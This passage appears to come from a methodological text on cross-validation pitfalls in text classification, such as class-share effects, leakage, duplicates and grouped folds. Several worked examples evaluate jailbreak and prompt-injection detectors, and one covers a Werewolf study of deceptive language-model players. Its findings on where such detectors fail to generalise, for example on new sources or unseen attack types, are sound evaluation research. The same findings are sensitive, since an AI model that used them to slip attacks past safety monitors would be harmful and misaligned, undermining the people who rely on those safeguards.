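A fourth network had learned almost nothing and gave nearly the same answer for every image, so its score depended on how many images of each class fell in the test portion. Stratification halved the variance of its accuracy and cut the variance of its Brier score by a factor of 35. Eve and colleagues recommend stratifying every classification task, since it takes no extra effort, but found that stratification doesn't replace repeated splitting.

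The two classes in that experiment were equally common, so it doesn't show how much stratification helps when positives are rare. Stratification should help more in that case, since recall is much noisier in a fold with two positives than in one with five. It mainly improves the fold scores and their average. If the classifier is stable, the pooled recall is 17 out of 25 however the author arranges the folds.

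Stratified folds also leave the number of positives at 25, so the interval still runs from 48% to 83%. They give every fold the dataset's class balance, even when that balance exists only because equal numbers of each class were collected.

### Scores that change with the class share

Recall is a proportion of the positives, and specificity is the proportion of negatives that the classifier leaves unflagged. Neither depends on how many texts of each class there are. Precision does, because its denominator mixes correctly flagged positives with wrongly flagged negatives, and the latter become more numerous as negatives do. If R is recall, f is the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) and π is the share of positives, then

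precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

In *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer use a classifier with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90% to show the size of the effect. Its behaviour towards each class never changes, yet its scores vary enormously with the class share:

| Share of positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Mean of recall and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
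| 50% | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 10% | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.890 | 0.850 |
| 1% | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.899 | 0.850 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.900 | 0.850 |

Balanced accuracy, in the last column, stays constant. So does ROC-AUC, though Liu and colleagues warn that it can look good when positives are very rare, because a low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms. F1 depends on class share because precision does. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) review the history of F1 and object that it stresses one class and that the harmonic mean has little theoretical justification.

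A detector's precision in use can therefore be far from its precision in cross-validation. The example classifier raised 3 false alarms on 475 ordinary messages, a rate of 0.6%, and its pooled precision was 85% with 5% positives. If only one message in a thousand were an attempt, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 10%. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.2% to 1.8%, which puts precision between 4% and 24% even if recall is exactly 68%.

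When a paper cites a cross-validated F1 to support an F1 from a test set, the two scores are comparable only if both datasets have about the same share of positives. Otherwise the scores will differ even if the classifier behaves identically on both.

### The clinical jailbreak detector

Nguyen and colleagues, who cited cross-validation as support for their detector's robustness, report such a pair of scores. Their detector judges the messages that medical students type to a simulated patient. Four language models first rate each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction, and a simple classifier then uses the four ratings to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. "Jailbreak" here covers any attempt to push the simulation off course, including silly or irrelevant remarks. The researchers compared seven classifiers for the second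 stage, training them on prompts from 147 conversations and testing them on prompts from 11 others.

The logistic regression had a mean F1 of 0.912 in five-fold cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 0.014 across folds. Its F1 on the test set was 0.770, about ten standard deviations below that mean.

#### The number of jailbreaks in the test set

The paper doesn't state how many of its 281 test prompts were jailbreaks, but the number can be worked out from the test recalls of its seven classifiers. These were 0.7213, 0.8197 (twice), 0.8033, 0.8361 (twice) and 0.8525, which correspond to 44, 50, 49, 51 and 52 jailbreaks detected out of 61. A total of 122 jailbreaks would fit the same recalls but not the published accuracies, so 61 of the prompts, or 21.7%, were jailbreaks.

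The logistic regression therefore found 52 jailbreaks, missed 9 and raised 22 false alarms on 220 ordinary prompts. The Wilson interval for its recall of 85% is 74% to 92%, and would be wider if it accounted for all the prompts coming from 11 conversations.

#### The class share in the folds

A similar calculation gives the share of jailbreaks in cross-validation. A classifier's errors are the positives it misses, which make up π(1 − R) of all texts, and its false alarms, which make up πR(1 − P)/P, where P is precision. Adding them gives

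1 − accuracy = π(1 + R/P − 2R)

In cross-validation, the logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.9127, a precision of 0.9246 and a recall of 0.8996. Together, these scores imply that jailbreaks made up 50.2% of the folds. The other six classifiers' scores imply between 50.2% and 50.4%. If jailbreaks had made up 21.7% of the folds, as they did in the test set, the same precision and recall would have meant an accuracy of 0.962.

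The formula is only approximate here because the published figures are averages over folds, but the resulting error is far too small to turn 22% into 50%. The decision tree's cross-validated ROC-AUC and accuracy are identical, at 0.8745 ± 0.0168, which separately suggests that the classes were the same size. A decision tree with scikit-learn's default settings usually gives yes-or-no answers without intermediate probabilities. Its ROC-AUC is then the mean of recall and specificity, which equals accuracy when the two classes are the same size.

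So the figures in the five-fold table are possible only if the folds had about equal numbers of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because the paper doesn't report the share of each class in the training prompts or mention balancing them. The training conversations may have contained jailbreaks at more than twice the rate of the test conversations, or the researchers may have balanced the classes by dropping ordinary prompts or repeating jailbreak prompts. Repeating prompts before the split would put copies of the same prompt in both the training and test portions.

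#### How much of the fall is class balance

Since recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the class share, the cross-validated F1 can be recalculated for a set with 21.7% jailbreaks. The cross-validated precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of 7.3% with equal classes, and the precision formula does the rest:

| Logistic regression | Five folds, as published | Five folds, recalculated for 21.7% jailbreaks | Test set |
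|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.852 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.073 (implied) | 0.073 | 0.100 |
| Precision | 0.925 | 0.773 | 0.703 |
| F1 | 0.912 | 0.831 | 0.770 |
| Accuracy | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.890 |

About 8 of the 14 points between the two published F1 scores come from the change in class balance. The remaining 6 could be due to chance. With 61 jailbreaks and 220 ordinary prompts, the test F1 has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, even if the prompts are independent.

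For the other six classifiers, the recalculated F1 lies between 0.75 and 0.83, and the test score is still lower, by 3.5 points for the random forest and up to 11 for the decision tree. All seven classifiers scored below their recalculated F1 on the test set, but they share the same 281 prompts and four input numbers, so this is much weaker evidence than seven separate tests would be.

#### Features tuned on the same conversations

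There is also a reason to expect a real gap. Nguyen and colleagues used the 147 training conversations to tune the four rating models as well as to train the classifiers. Each round of cross-validation held out a fifth of the training prompts from the classifiers' training only. The rating models had already learned from human ratings of prompts in those conversations, so their ratings of the held-out prompts were probably more accurate than their ratings of new ones would be.

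A table in the paper's appendix hints at the size of this effect by giving test results for classifiers that used human ratings instead of predicted ones. With human ratings, the logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.855 on the 281 test prompts, compared with 0.770 with predicted ratings. Across the seven classifiers, the loss from using predicted ratings ranged from 6.5 to 21 points. The recalculated cross-validation score of 0.831 is closer to the result with human ratings, as expected if the rating models had partly memorised the ratings of the training prompts. With 61 jailbreaks, the differences are too small to confirm this. Tuning the rating models again in every round, without the held-out conversations, would remove the problem but require 20 fine-tuning runs.

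#### Two kinds of ROC-AUC

The logistic regression's ROC-AUC was 0.967 in cross-validation and 0.876 on the test set, but these are different quantities. For all seven classifiers, the test figure equals the mean of recall and specificity to four decimal places, which for the logistic regression is (0.8525 + 0.9000)/2 = 0.8762. This happens when a script calculates the area from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, which discards the ranking that ROC-AUC is meant to measure.

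The comparable figure for cross-validation is the mean of its recall and implied specificity, 0.913. On this measure, the fall is under four points instead of nine. The paper doesn't report the true test ROC-AUC, which can't be worked out from the published scores but is probably higher than 0.876.

#### The researchers' own reading

Nguyen and colleagues mainly conclude that ratings predicted by language models can replace human annotation in a jailbreak detector. Their best evidence is the test set, where the conversations were new to both stages. There, the logistic regression caught 52 of 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged a tenth of the ordinary prompts. They acknowledge that the predicted ratings do worse than human ones and attribute the loss to errors in the first stage. They don't discuss why F1 is so much lower on the test set than in cross-validation, but they published precision,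 recall and accuracy for both, which these calculations require.

They also read the test prompts that at least four of the seven classifiers got wrong. Some were real classifier errors, such as those on prompts where students politely asked the simulated patient for the diagnosis. Others had doubtful labels. For example, the annotators had marked "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak, though it is a reasonable question for a patient. With 61 positives, each doubtful label changes recall by 1.6 points, so five of them would account for more than half of the logistic regression's 9 misses.

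## Faults that all five folds share

Cross-validation tests a classifier on texts outside its training set, but those texts can resemble the training texts far more than future texts will. A fold can represent new texts only if its texts are as independent of the training texts as the new ones will be.

Suppose that the 250 spam messages in the running example came from 25 templates, with ten messages from each. If a researcher assigns them to folds at random, a held-out spam message will almost always have others from its template in the training folds, about seven on average. If next month's spam uses new templates, all five fold scores will be too high by about the same amount, so their spread won't reveal the problem. The spread may even shrink as the scores rise, because with 100 messages per fold, chance alone produces a fold SD of 3.25 points at 88% accuracy but only 1.0 at 99%.

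Some of these faults come from the data, and others are procedural errors that an author can correct by changing the order of two steps. The procedural errors are common. A survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which Roth cites, found that leakage had invalidated results in 294 published papers across 17 scientific fields. By mid-2024, its online version listed 648 papers in 30 fields.

### Features learned from the held-out labels

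*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined the two systems with the best published results for detecting hate speech on Twitter. Both had an F1 of at least 93% and used a popular dataset by Waseem and Hovy, whose tweets are labelled "sexist", "racist" or neither. Arango and colleagues could still retrieve 14,949 of its roughly 16,000 tweets, and 4,839 of those were hateful.

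Badjatiya and colleagues classified tweets in two stages. They first trained a neural network to predict the labels and kept the list of numbers it learned for each word. They then represented each tweet by the average of its words' lists and trained a set of decision trees on these averages. They ran ten-fold cross-validation only on the trees, after the network had learned from the labels of every tweet, including those that each round held out.

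Arango and colleagues reproduced the published result, with a macro-F1 of 93.1%. They then retrained the network in every round on the training folds alone and changed nothing else. Macro-F1 fell to 73.1%, and the share of sexist tweets that the system found fell from 87.5% to 47.8%.

Fitting preprocessing steps to all the data does much less harm when those steps ignore the labels. Roth compared scaling, outlier removal, dimension reduction and similar steps on up to 2,047 tabular datasets, fitting them either to all the data or to the training folds only. Fitting to all the data never raised ROC-AUC by as much as 0.005, and it lowered ROC-AUC by 0.007 when three steps were chained.

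The equivalent step for text is usually TF-IDF weighting, and fitting it to all the data can be harmless. For example, if a word occurs in 10 of the 400 training messages and in 12 of all 500, the logarithm that measures its rarity is 3.69 for the training set and 3.73 for the full set. A word that occurs only in held-out messages enters the vocabulary, but a logistic regression that shrinks its coefficients gives it a weight of zero because no training message contains it. The held-out messages therefore shift a few weights slightly without adding any information about their labels. Fitting the step inside each round is still better, because it takes no extra effort.

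If a step run on all the messages uses the labels, the risk of an inflated score grows with the number of words. In a set of 500 messages with random labels and 5,000 words that each occur in ten messages, about ten words will occur only in spam or only in ordinary messages by chance. An author who selects the most predictive words from all 500 messages will choose those ten. They will also correctly classify the held-out messages that contain them, because the author used those messages to choose the words. If the author selects words from the training folds alone, about 60 words in each round will occur in only one class of the training messages, but they will be right only half the time on the held-out messages.

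In real data, Roth found that choosing features with all the labels before cross-validation raised ROC-AUC by only 0.001 on average in 72 datasets with fewer features than rows. In 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, the increase averaged 0.018 and reached 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows. Text datasets often have many more distinct words than texts, which is beyond that range, and Roth leaves open how far the results apply to them. The clinical jailbreak detector of Nguyen and colleagues has a related fault, because its rating models had already been trained on human ratings of the held-out prompts.

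### Copies on both sides of the split

Agrawal and Awekar, who built the other hate-speech system, had too few hateful tweets and used a common remedy, oversampling, by putting three copies of each one into the dataset. Because they did this before dividing the data, copies of the same tweet landed in both the training and test portions. Arango and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 94.5% when they reproduced this method, and 79.6% when they divided the data first and copied only training tweets.

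Arango and colleagues show how much a system can gain from copies alone by imagining a program that calls a test tweet hateful if it has seen an identical one in training. With 15% of the data in the test portion, they calculate that 38% of hateful tweets have copies in both the training and test portions, and they put the program's F1 at 66%. This understates the problem, because most of the other 62% have no copy in the test portion and so don't count against the program. Of the hateful copies in the test portion, 98% have a twin in training (1 − 0.15²), and the program would score about 99%. With five folds, 96% of held-out copies would have a twin in training.

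Many datasets contain copies that nobody made on purpose, such as reposts and form letters. If a share d of the held-out texts have copies in the training folds, and the classifier gets all of those right, then an accuracy of a on new texts becomes

measured accuracy = a + d(1 − a)

If the spam filter is 88% accurate on messages with no duplicates in the training folds, duplicates of 10% of the held-out messages in those folds raise the score to 89.2%, and duplicates of half of them raise it to 94%.

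Roth measured the effect of duplicates by copying test rows into the training data. When 10% of the test rows had copies, ROC-AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.026 in the models that memorise most easily. Decision trees gained the most, followed by nearest-neighbour prediction and random forests, while logistic regression and naive Bayes gained least. Roth expects neural networks without regularisation to gain at least as much as random forests, but did not test any.

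Oversampling inflates scores most on small datasets. In Roth's experiments it inflated ROC-AUC by 0.247 with 50 rows, 0.109 with 500 and 0.069 with 2,000. Roth is inconsistent about whether the oversampled copies ended up on both sides of the split, so these figures are less reliable than those for duplicates.

### Two users and most of the hate

After these corrections, both hate-speech systems still had an advantage that they would lose in real use. The dataset contains tweets by 1,590 users, but eight of them wrote all the racist tweets. One user wrote 96% of the racist tweets, another wrote 44% of the sexist ones, and together they wrote 65% of the hateful tweets.

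Arango and colleagues calculate that a program that recognised these two people and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless would have an F1 of 87%. Judging by the shares they give, this is the average weighted by class size, and the macro-F1 would be about 84%. Even so, the program would beat both corrected systems without using any information about hate speech. The systems didn't receive user names as input, but a prolific user's favourite topics and phrases can identify that user almost as well.

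To remove this advantage, Arango and colleagues divided the tweets so that no user appeared in both training and test data. They did this in three ways and averaged the results. They also trained both systems on the whole dataset and tested them on the 9,000 tweets in the SemEval 2019 hate-speech data.

| Test | Classes | Macro-F1, Badjatiya and colleagues | Macro-F1, Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|---|
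| Ten folds, original procedure | 3 | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Ten folds, corrected procedure | 3 | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Another dataset (SemEval) | 2 | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Users absent from training | 2 | 43.9% | 34.9% |

The last two rows merge "racist" and "sexist" into one class, so they are not strictly comparable with the others, but merging the classes cannot explain such a large drop. A program that flagged nothing would have a macro-F1 of 37% on the SemEval tweets and about 32% on the unseen users. On unseen users, Agrawal and Awekar's system found 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

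The test on unseen users is harsh, however, because in one of the three divisions all 4,099 hateful training tweets came from three people. A classifier trained on hate speech by only three people may fail on other users even if it isn't relying on user identity. The low scores therefore reflect both an inflated estimate and a dataset too narrow to teach the task.

Arango and colleagues tried to widen the dataset by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from a third collection. The two systems then had macro-F1 scores of 78.4% and 75.8% in ten-fold cross-validation, with each user's tweets kept in one fold, but 51.6% and 54.1% on the SemEval tweets. F1 on the hateful class rose more, from about 21% to 53% and 62%, which Arango and colleagues present as evidence of better generalisation. But labelling every SemEval tweet hateful would give an F1 of 59% on that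 class, and the retrained systems did label most of them hateful.

The gap of more than 20 points between the grouped folds and SemEval also shows that splitting the data by user doesn't split it by source. The added tweets may have created a new shortcut, since all 1,430 were hateful. Any sign that a tweet came from the added collection revealed its label, and both the training and test data contained such tweets.

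### Datasets assembled from many sources

Safety researchers often build datasets by taking harmful prompts from some collections and harmless ones from others. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how this affects cross-validation scores. Fomin combined 18 public datasets of ordinary prompts, jailbreaks, prompt injections and other harmful requests. Together they contained about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were logistic regressions on the internal activations of a language model reading the prompt.

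Fomin scored the classifiers with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-dataset-out, which trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats until each dataset has been left out once. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, which left 17 rounds.

| Language model | ROC-AUC, five folds | ROC-AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
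| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the printed scores for the smallest model imply 16.9. Six of the datasets came with an official test portion, and on these the Llama-based classifier scored 0.997. Five-fold cross-validation would have agreed almost perfectly with that test score, but both figures came from sources the classifier had seen in training.

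Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Shortcuts like this are sometimes visible in a classifier's weights. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), one of a detector's highest-weighted features was the token "url_0", apparently a leftover from preprocessing.

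Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. In five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was missing from training. When Fomin deleted 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets, ROC-AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim those features caused the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their sources failed to close it.

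Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated the score. ROC-AUC is undefined for a test set with one class, so Fomin pooled the outputs of 17 models into one ranking. Forman and Scholz showed that pooling can lower the ROC-AUC even when every model ranks well. But differences in scale between models also matter when a classifier is used, because nobody can reset the threshold for a new source without labelled examples from it.

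The margin of error is also wider than it looks. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the leave-one-dataset-out score, but that interval treats the 105,000 prompts as independent. For a claim about new sources, there are only 17 observations, one per dataset. The Llama-based classifier's accuracy on these datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16 points. If the datasets were a random sample of sources, the interval for the mean would be about ±8 points, and the accuracy on any one new source could be almost anything above 45%.

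### Attack types missing from training

New attacks can differ from the training data in type as well as in source. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (November 2026) measures this with a fine-tuned language model of moderate size and 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. The detector scored 100% with all three random seeds on a random 10% of the training pool held out for testing. On a separate test set that included three attack types absent from training, the same configuration scored 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds. Labeling every prompt malicious would have scored 66%.

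The random split used 90% of the prompts for training and 10% for testing. The author built the prompts from a small set of templates and documents, and 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. Every attack type in the test set also occurred in training, and five random folds would have the same weakness.

Of these two advantages, familiar types mattered more. The separate test set used only new documents and new wording, and the detector still caught every attack of the types it had trained on. All its misses were attacks of the withheld types. The 100% result was roughly right for new examples of familiar attacks, but it did not measure performance on unfamiliar ones.

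Adding 24 examples of the two larger withheld types raised accuracy on a test subset from 66.7% to 96.5%. But those examples were all malicious, and the detector learned to treat the form of the text as a sign of attack. On a separate set of harmless prompts written in one of these forms, its accuracy fell from 92% to 9.3%. No split of the dataset would have revealed this, because the dataset contained no harmless prompts of that form.

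### Grouped folds and the choice of group

Grouped folds are the usual remedy when texts belong together. Leave-one-source-out is the extreme case, with one source in each fold. The hard part is choosing how to group the texts.

The right group is the largest unit that future texts will not share with the training texts. A spam filter for one person's inbox will keep seeing the same correspondents, so keeping all of each sender's emails in one fold would make the test harder than real use. If the filter is for other people's inboxes, the group should be the inbox. Lucca's email folds were grouped by thread, which is stricter than random folds but less strict than grouping by inbox.

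If texts can be related in more than one way, for example by author and by template, the safest approach is to group together any two texts that share either one. Near-duplicates can be grouped the same way. This sometimes puts most of the dataset in one group, in which case the data can't be used to answer the question.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Tells of a Lying Machine* that they used folds without groups. They studied 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to the wolf side and the others try to find them. Language models played all the roles. A classifier using short character sequences distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, where guessing would give about 51%.

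The folds divided individual statements, so statements from one game or one speaker could appear in both the training and test data. A game contributed 36 statements on average, about three per player, and players normally keep their roles throughout a game. A classifier that matched a test statement to the same player's training statements could therefore copy their label. Cui and colleagues say that the accuracies don't estimate performance on unseen games, and use them only to show that the roles differ in language.

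They also trained a different classifier on one language model's statements at a time and tested it on the other models' statements. Its average accuracy was 52.7%, close to guessing. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, partly because the second used a much smaller training set, but the result gives a reason to doubt that accuracy would stay at 88.1% with different speakers.

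When folds are grouped, the precision of the score depends on the number of groups rather than the number of texts. A few very large groups can also make folds unusable. In the Waseem and Hovy data, holding out the user who posted the most racist tweets would leave fewer than 200 of the roughly 1,800 racist tweets for training.

Groups can also be too similar to provide a real test. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, held out five types of jailbreak prompt, one at a time. On each type, their detector still had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 and missed at most 8% of the prompts. However, three of the types belonged to the same family, so when one of them was held out, the other two stayed in the training data. The type labels for most prompts came from classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80%, so some prompts of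 the held-out type probably stayed in the training data too.

Nearly all the jailbreaks and harmless prompts came from a single collection, so Hawkins and colleagues tested new types of jailbreak from a source already in the training data. In Fomin's experiment, where the whole source was new, accuracy on the two jailbreak datasets was 70.8%. When Fomin held out entire categories instead of single datasets, accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on one of the two datasets of such requests had improved accuracy on the other.

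Time can act as a group too. If topics or tactics change, a classifier must learn from old texts and work on newer ones, but random folds let it train on texts written after the ones it is tested on. Roth compared random folds with training only on the past, keeping the training sets the same size. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, random folds raised ROC-AUC by 0.023 on average, but only 57% of the datasets showed any increase. On 92 datasets of currency prices, which should have no predictable pattern over time, the difference was −0.006.

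### Labels that are wrong in the same way

Splitting the data into different folds cannot reveal labelling errors, because the same labelling rules apply in every fold. How these errors affect the score depends on whether they follow a pattern.

If 5% of the 500 messages have the wrong label and the errors are random, a filter with a true accuracy of 88% will appear to have about 84%, because its correct answers on mislabelled messages count as errors. Suppose instead that the annotators marked every message mentioning an invoice as spam. These messages make up a tenth of the dataset, and half of them are legitimate, so again 5% of the labels are wrong. The filter learns the annotators' rule and matches the labels on these messages in every fold. If it labels 88% of the other messages correctly, cross-validation reports 89%, while its true accuracy is 84%.

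The usual checks miss errors of this kind. Two annotators who follow the same mistaken guideline will agree. Reading the texts that most classifiers get wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues did, can expose labels that contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, but it would miss the invoices because the classifiers and the annotators agree about them.

Labels can also be accurate but record something other than what the classifier is thought to detect. In the Werewolf study, each label is the role that the game assigned to a player. Cui and colleagues point out that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken, so a classifier trained on these labels is not necessarily a lie detector. They did not check whether any statement was true. They also trained the classifier to tell villagers from the special roles on the villagers' side, a comparison that involves no wolves. It scored 89.8%,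 slightly higher than it did on wolves and villagers. Cross-validation on these labels cannot show whether the classifier detects lies or only roles.

An author can test for systematic labelling errors by asking someone who didn't label the original data to relabel a random sample of texts, including ones the classifier got right. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 200 texts would contain about ten errors, enough to notice a pattern.

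### Texts that a pretrained model has already read

Many text classifiers start from a language model trained on a large part of the public internet. If the dataset was online at the time, its texts may have been in the training data, possibly with their labels. Each round of cross-validation would then start from a model already trained on the held-out texts, which inflates accuracy as duplicates do. If the model has memorized the correct labels of half the messages, an accuracy of 88% on new messages becomes 94% in all five folds.

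Neither grouped folds nor leave-one-dataset-out can remove any exposure a language model had to the datasets during training, because it happened before the data was split. All of Fomin's datasets are public, and several had been online for years before Qwen-3.5 came out in February 2026. Fomin searched for copies shared between the datasets and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates, all of them harmless, but that search cannot detect copies in a language model's training data. The leave-one-dataset-out scores could therefore be too high too. The Qwen models had the lowest scores of the four, so if they had seen the datasets, it didn't help them much.

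A model's earlier exposure to test texts is easier to show when its training data is documented. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* includes a test on 60 human-written injections from a public dataset released by the company deepset. Deepset's own detector, trained on another part of that dataset, caught 98.3% of them. The paper's newly trained detector caught 22.2%, and two widely used detectors from the company ProtectAI caught fewer than half. An author who fine-tuned deepset's detector on the full dataset could run five-fold cross-validation correctly, with every step inside the folds, and still hold out texts that were in the detector's original training data, with their labels.

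This experiment tested exposure during fine-tuning, where the labels were certainly present. It doesn't show how much a general language model gains when a dataset is among the billions of pages it was trained on. That gain is probably smaller, and it is hard to measure because developers rarely publish their full training data.

The most reliable protection is to test on texts written after the model's training data ended, or on texts that have never been public. The 5,441 synthetic prompts meet this condition because their author wrote them years after the detector's language model was released. If a classifier does clearly worse on a few hundred such texts than on older ones of the same kind and difficulty, exposure is a likely reason.

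## Comparing and choosing classifiers by their fold scores

Many papers run cross-validation on several classifiers and name the one with the highest fold mean as the best. Some of the faults that distort a single score cancel in a comparison because they affect both classifiers about equally, but others affect one classifier more. Duplicates raise the score of a decision tree more than they raise the score of a logistic regression, and a language model whose pretraining data included the dataset has an advantage that a word-count model can't have. Comparing classifiers also creates two new problems. The usual significance test wrongly treats the folds as independent, and the winner's score is usually too high.

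### Pairing

Suppose two spam filters label the same 500 messages. Filter A gets 440 right and filter B gets 450, a gap of two percentage points. If each filter had its own 500 messages, the gap would have a standard error of about two points and would be weak evidence that B is better. But because the filters share their messages, only the messages that one gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better.

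If exactly one filter is right on 30 messages, B must have been right on 20 of them and A on 10. Two equally good filters would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. If they disagree on only 12 messages, B was right on 11 and A on 1, and equally good filters would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.6% of the time. The same two-point gap is weak evidence in the first case and strong evidence in the second, so readers can't judge the difference from a paper that prints only the two accuracies.

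This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. It suits two prompted models because they stay the same across folds. For trained classifiers, it compares the particular models that the five rounds produced and does not account for how much retraining would change them.

Authors who have only fold scores can pair them if both classifiers used the same folds. They subtract one classifier's score from the other's in each fold and test whether the average difference is zero. A fold with many hard messages usually lowers both scores, and subtracting removes the shared part of that drop.

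### Why a plain t-test finds too many winners

The paired t-test divides the mean of the five differences by its standard error:

t = mean difference / (SD of the differences / √5)

With five folds, a t value beyond ±2.78 is significant at the 5% level. Dividing the SD by √5 assumes that the five differences between the classifiers' scores are independent, but any two rounds share three quarters of their training texts. If those texts happen to suit classifier B, B does better in all five folds. The differences are then similar, so their SD is small and t is too large.

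Researchers have known this for a long time. Thomas Dietterich compared five tests for choosing between algorithms in 1998, and Roth summarises the finding as showing that paired tests on shared folds are anti-conservative, which means that they report differences too readily. Nadeau and Bengio's correction of 2003, which allows for correlated folds, gives

corrected t = mean difference / (SD of the differences × √(1/5 + 1/4))

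With five folds, the correction always makes t a third smaller. If the differences in fold scores really have the correlation of 0.2 that the correction assumes, a plain t-test on two equally good classifiers gives a significant result about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

Adding more splits makes the plain t-test produce more false positives. With 20 random splits and the same correlation, about 40% of comparisons between equally good classifiers would come out significant. With enough splits, almost any pair will show a significant difference, because the formula treats every split as new evidence even though the texts stay the same.

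### RoBERTa against logistic regression

Atia and colleagues, who sort simulated maritime radio messages into four levels of urgency, published every fold score for two classifiers, a logistic regression on TF-IDF features and a fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa. The folds divide the 1,591 messages outside the test set.

| Fold | Logistic regression, macro-F1 | RoBERTa, macro-F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
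| 1 | 0.6697 | 0.7235 | 0.0538 |
| 2 | 0.6996 | 0.7730 | 0.0734 |
| 3 | 0.6902 | 0.7426 | 0.0524 |
| 4 | 0.7037 | 0.7440 | 0.0403 |
| 5 | 0.7353 | 0.7370 | 0.0017 |
| Mean | 0.6997 | 0.7440 | 0.0443 |

RoBERTa wins all five folds. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks, because if two classifiers were equally good, one or the other would win all five about 6% of the time even if the folds were independent.

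The differences have an SD of 2.66 points. The two tests then give:

| | Standard error | t | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paired t-test | 1.19 points | 3.7 | 0.02 | 1.1 to 7.7 points |
| Corrected t-test | 1.79 points | 2.5 | 0.07 | −0.5 to 9.4 points |

RoBERTa is significantly better under the plain test but not under the corrected one. The plain test ignores the correlation between fold scores, and the corrected test is too strict if retraining hardly changes the classifiers. The true p-value probably lies between the two, and five scores are too few to narrow the range further.

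Atia and colleagues did not run either test on the folds. They report a 95% interval for each classifier, 0.658 to 0.742 for logistic regression and 0.712 to 0.776 for RoBERTa. They calculate each interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the SD across folds, without dividing the SD by the square root of the number of folds. The intervals overlap, but each describes only one classifier, so the overlap doesn't show whether the classifiers differ.

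Atia and colleagues mainly compare the models on a separate test set of 281 messages, where logistic regression has a macro-F1 of 0.674 and RoBERTa 0.670. The accuracies, 68% and 67.6%, differ by one message. They call the two models "broadly comparable" on clean text and ask readers not to treat the cross-validation as a replacement for the test.

That is a fair description of the test result, but 281 messages are too few to rule out a useful advantage for RoBERTa. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the messages, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so a true 4-point lead for RoBERTa would be compatible with the observed result.

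RoBERTa's fold mean of 0.744 is puzzling because it lies above the 95% interval for its test score, 0.616 to 0.720, while logistic regression's score fell by only 2.6 points from the folds to the test set. Training set size can't explain RoBERTa's drop, because the final model was trained on slightly more messages (1,310) than the fold models (about 1,273). The final model may have had an unlucky training run, or the test messages may have been unusually hard for it. Retraining it with several seeds and scoring every version on the same 281 messages would help separate these explanations.

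The test set is big enough to detect a large gap between classifiers. Atia and colleagues also passed the messages through simulated radio noise and speech recognition. On the transcripts with medium noise, RoBERTa scored 0.619 and logistic regression 0.427, and McNemar's test on the same 281 messages gave a p-value of 0.000007.

### Twelve classifiers on 22 datasets

The correlation between folds matters more when authors compare many classifiers. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve classifiers, from support vector machines on TF-IDF features to fine-tuned language models with seven or eight billion parameters. It used 22 datasets of 5,000 to 860,424 texts each, with ten folds for most and five for the three largest. For each dataset, it marked the classifiers that were statistically tied with the best, using paired t-tests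 at the 95% level with a Bonferroni correction.

The Bonferroni correction adjusts for the number of tests. Someone who runs eleven tests at the 5% level has a good chance of at least one false positive, so the correction divides 5% by eleven and requires each p-value to be below 0.45%. It relies on each p-value being right, and Cunha and colleagues describe no adjustment for overlapping training sets.

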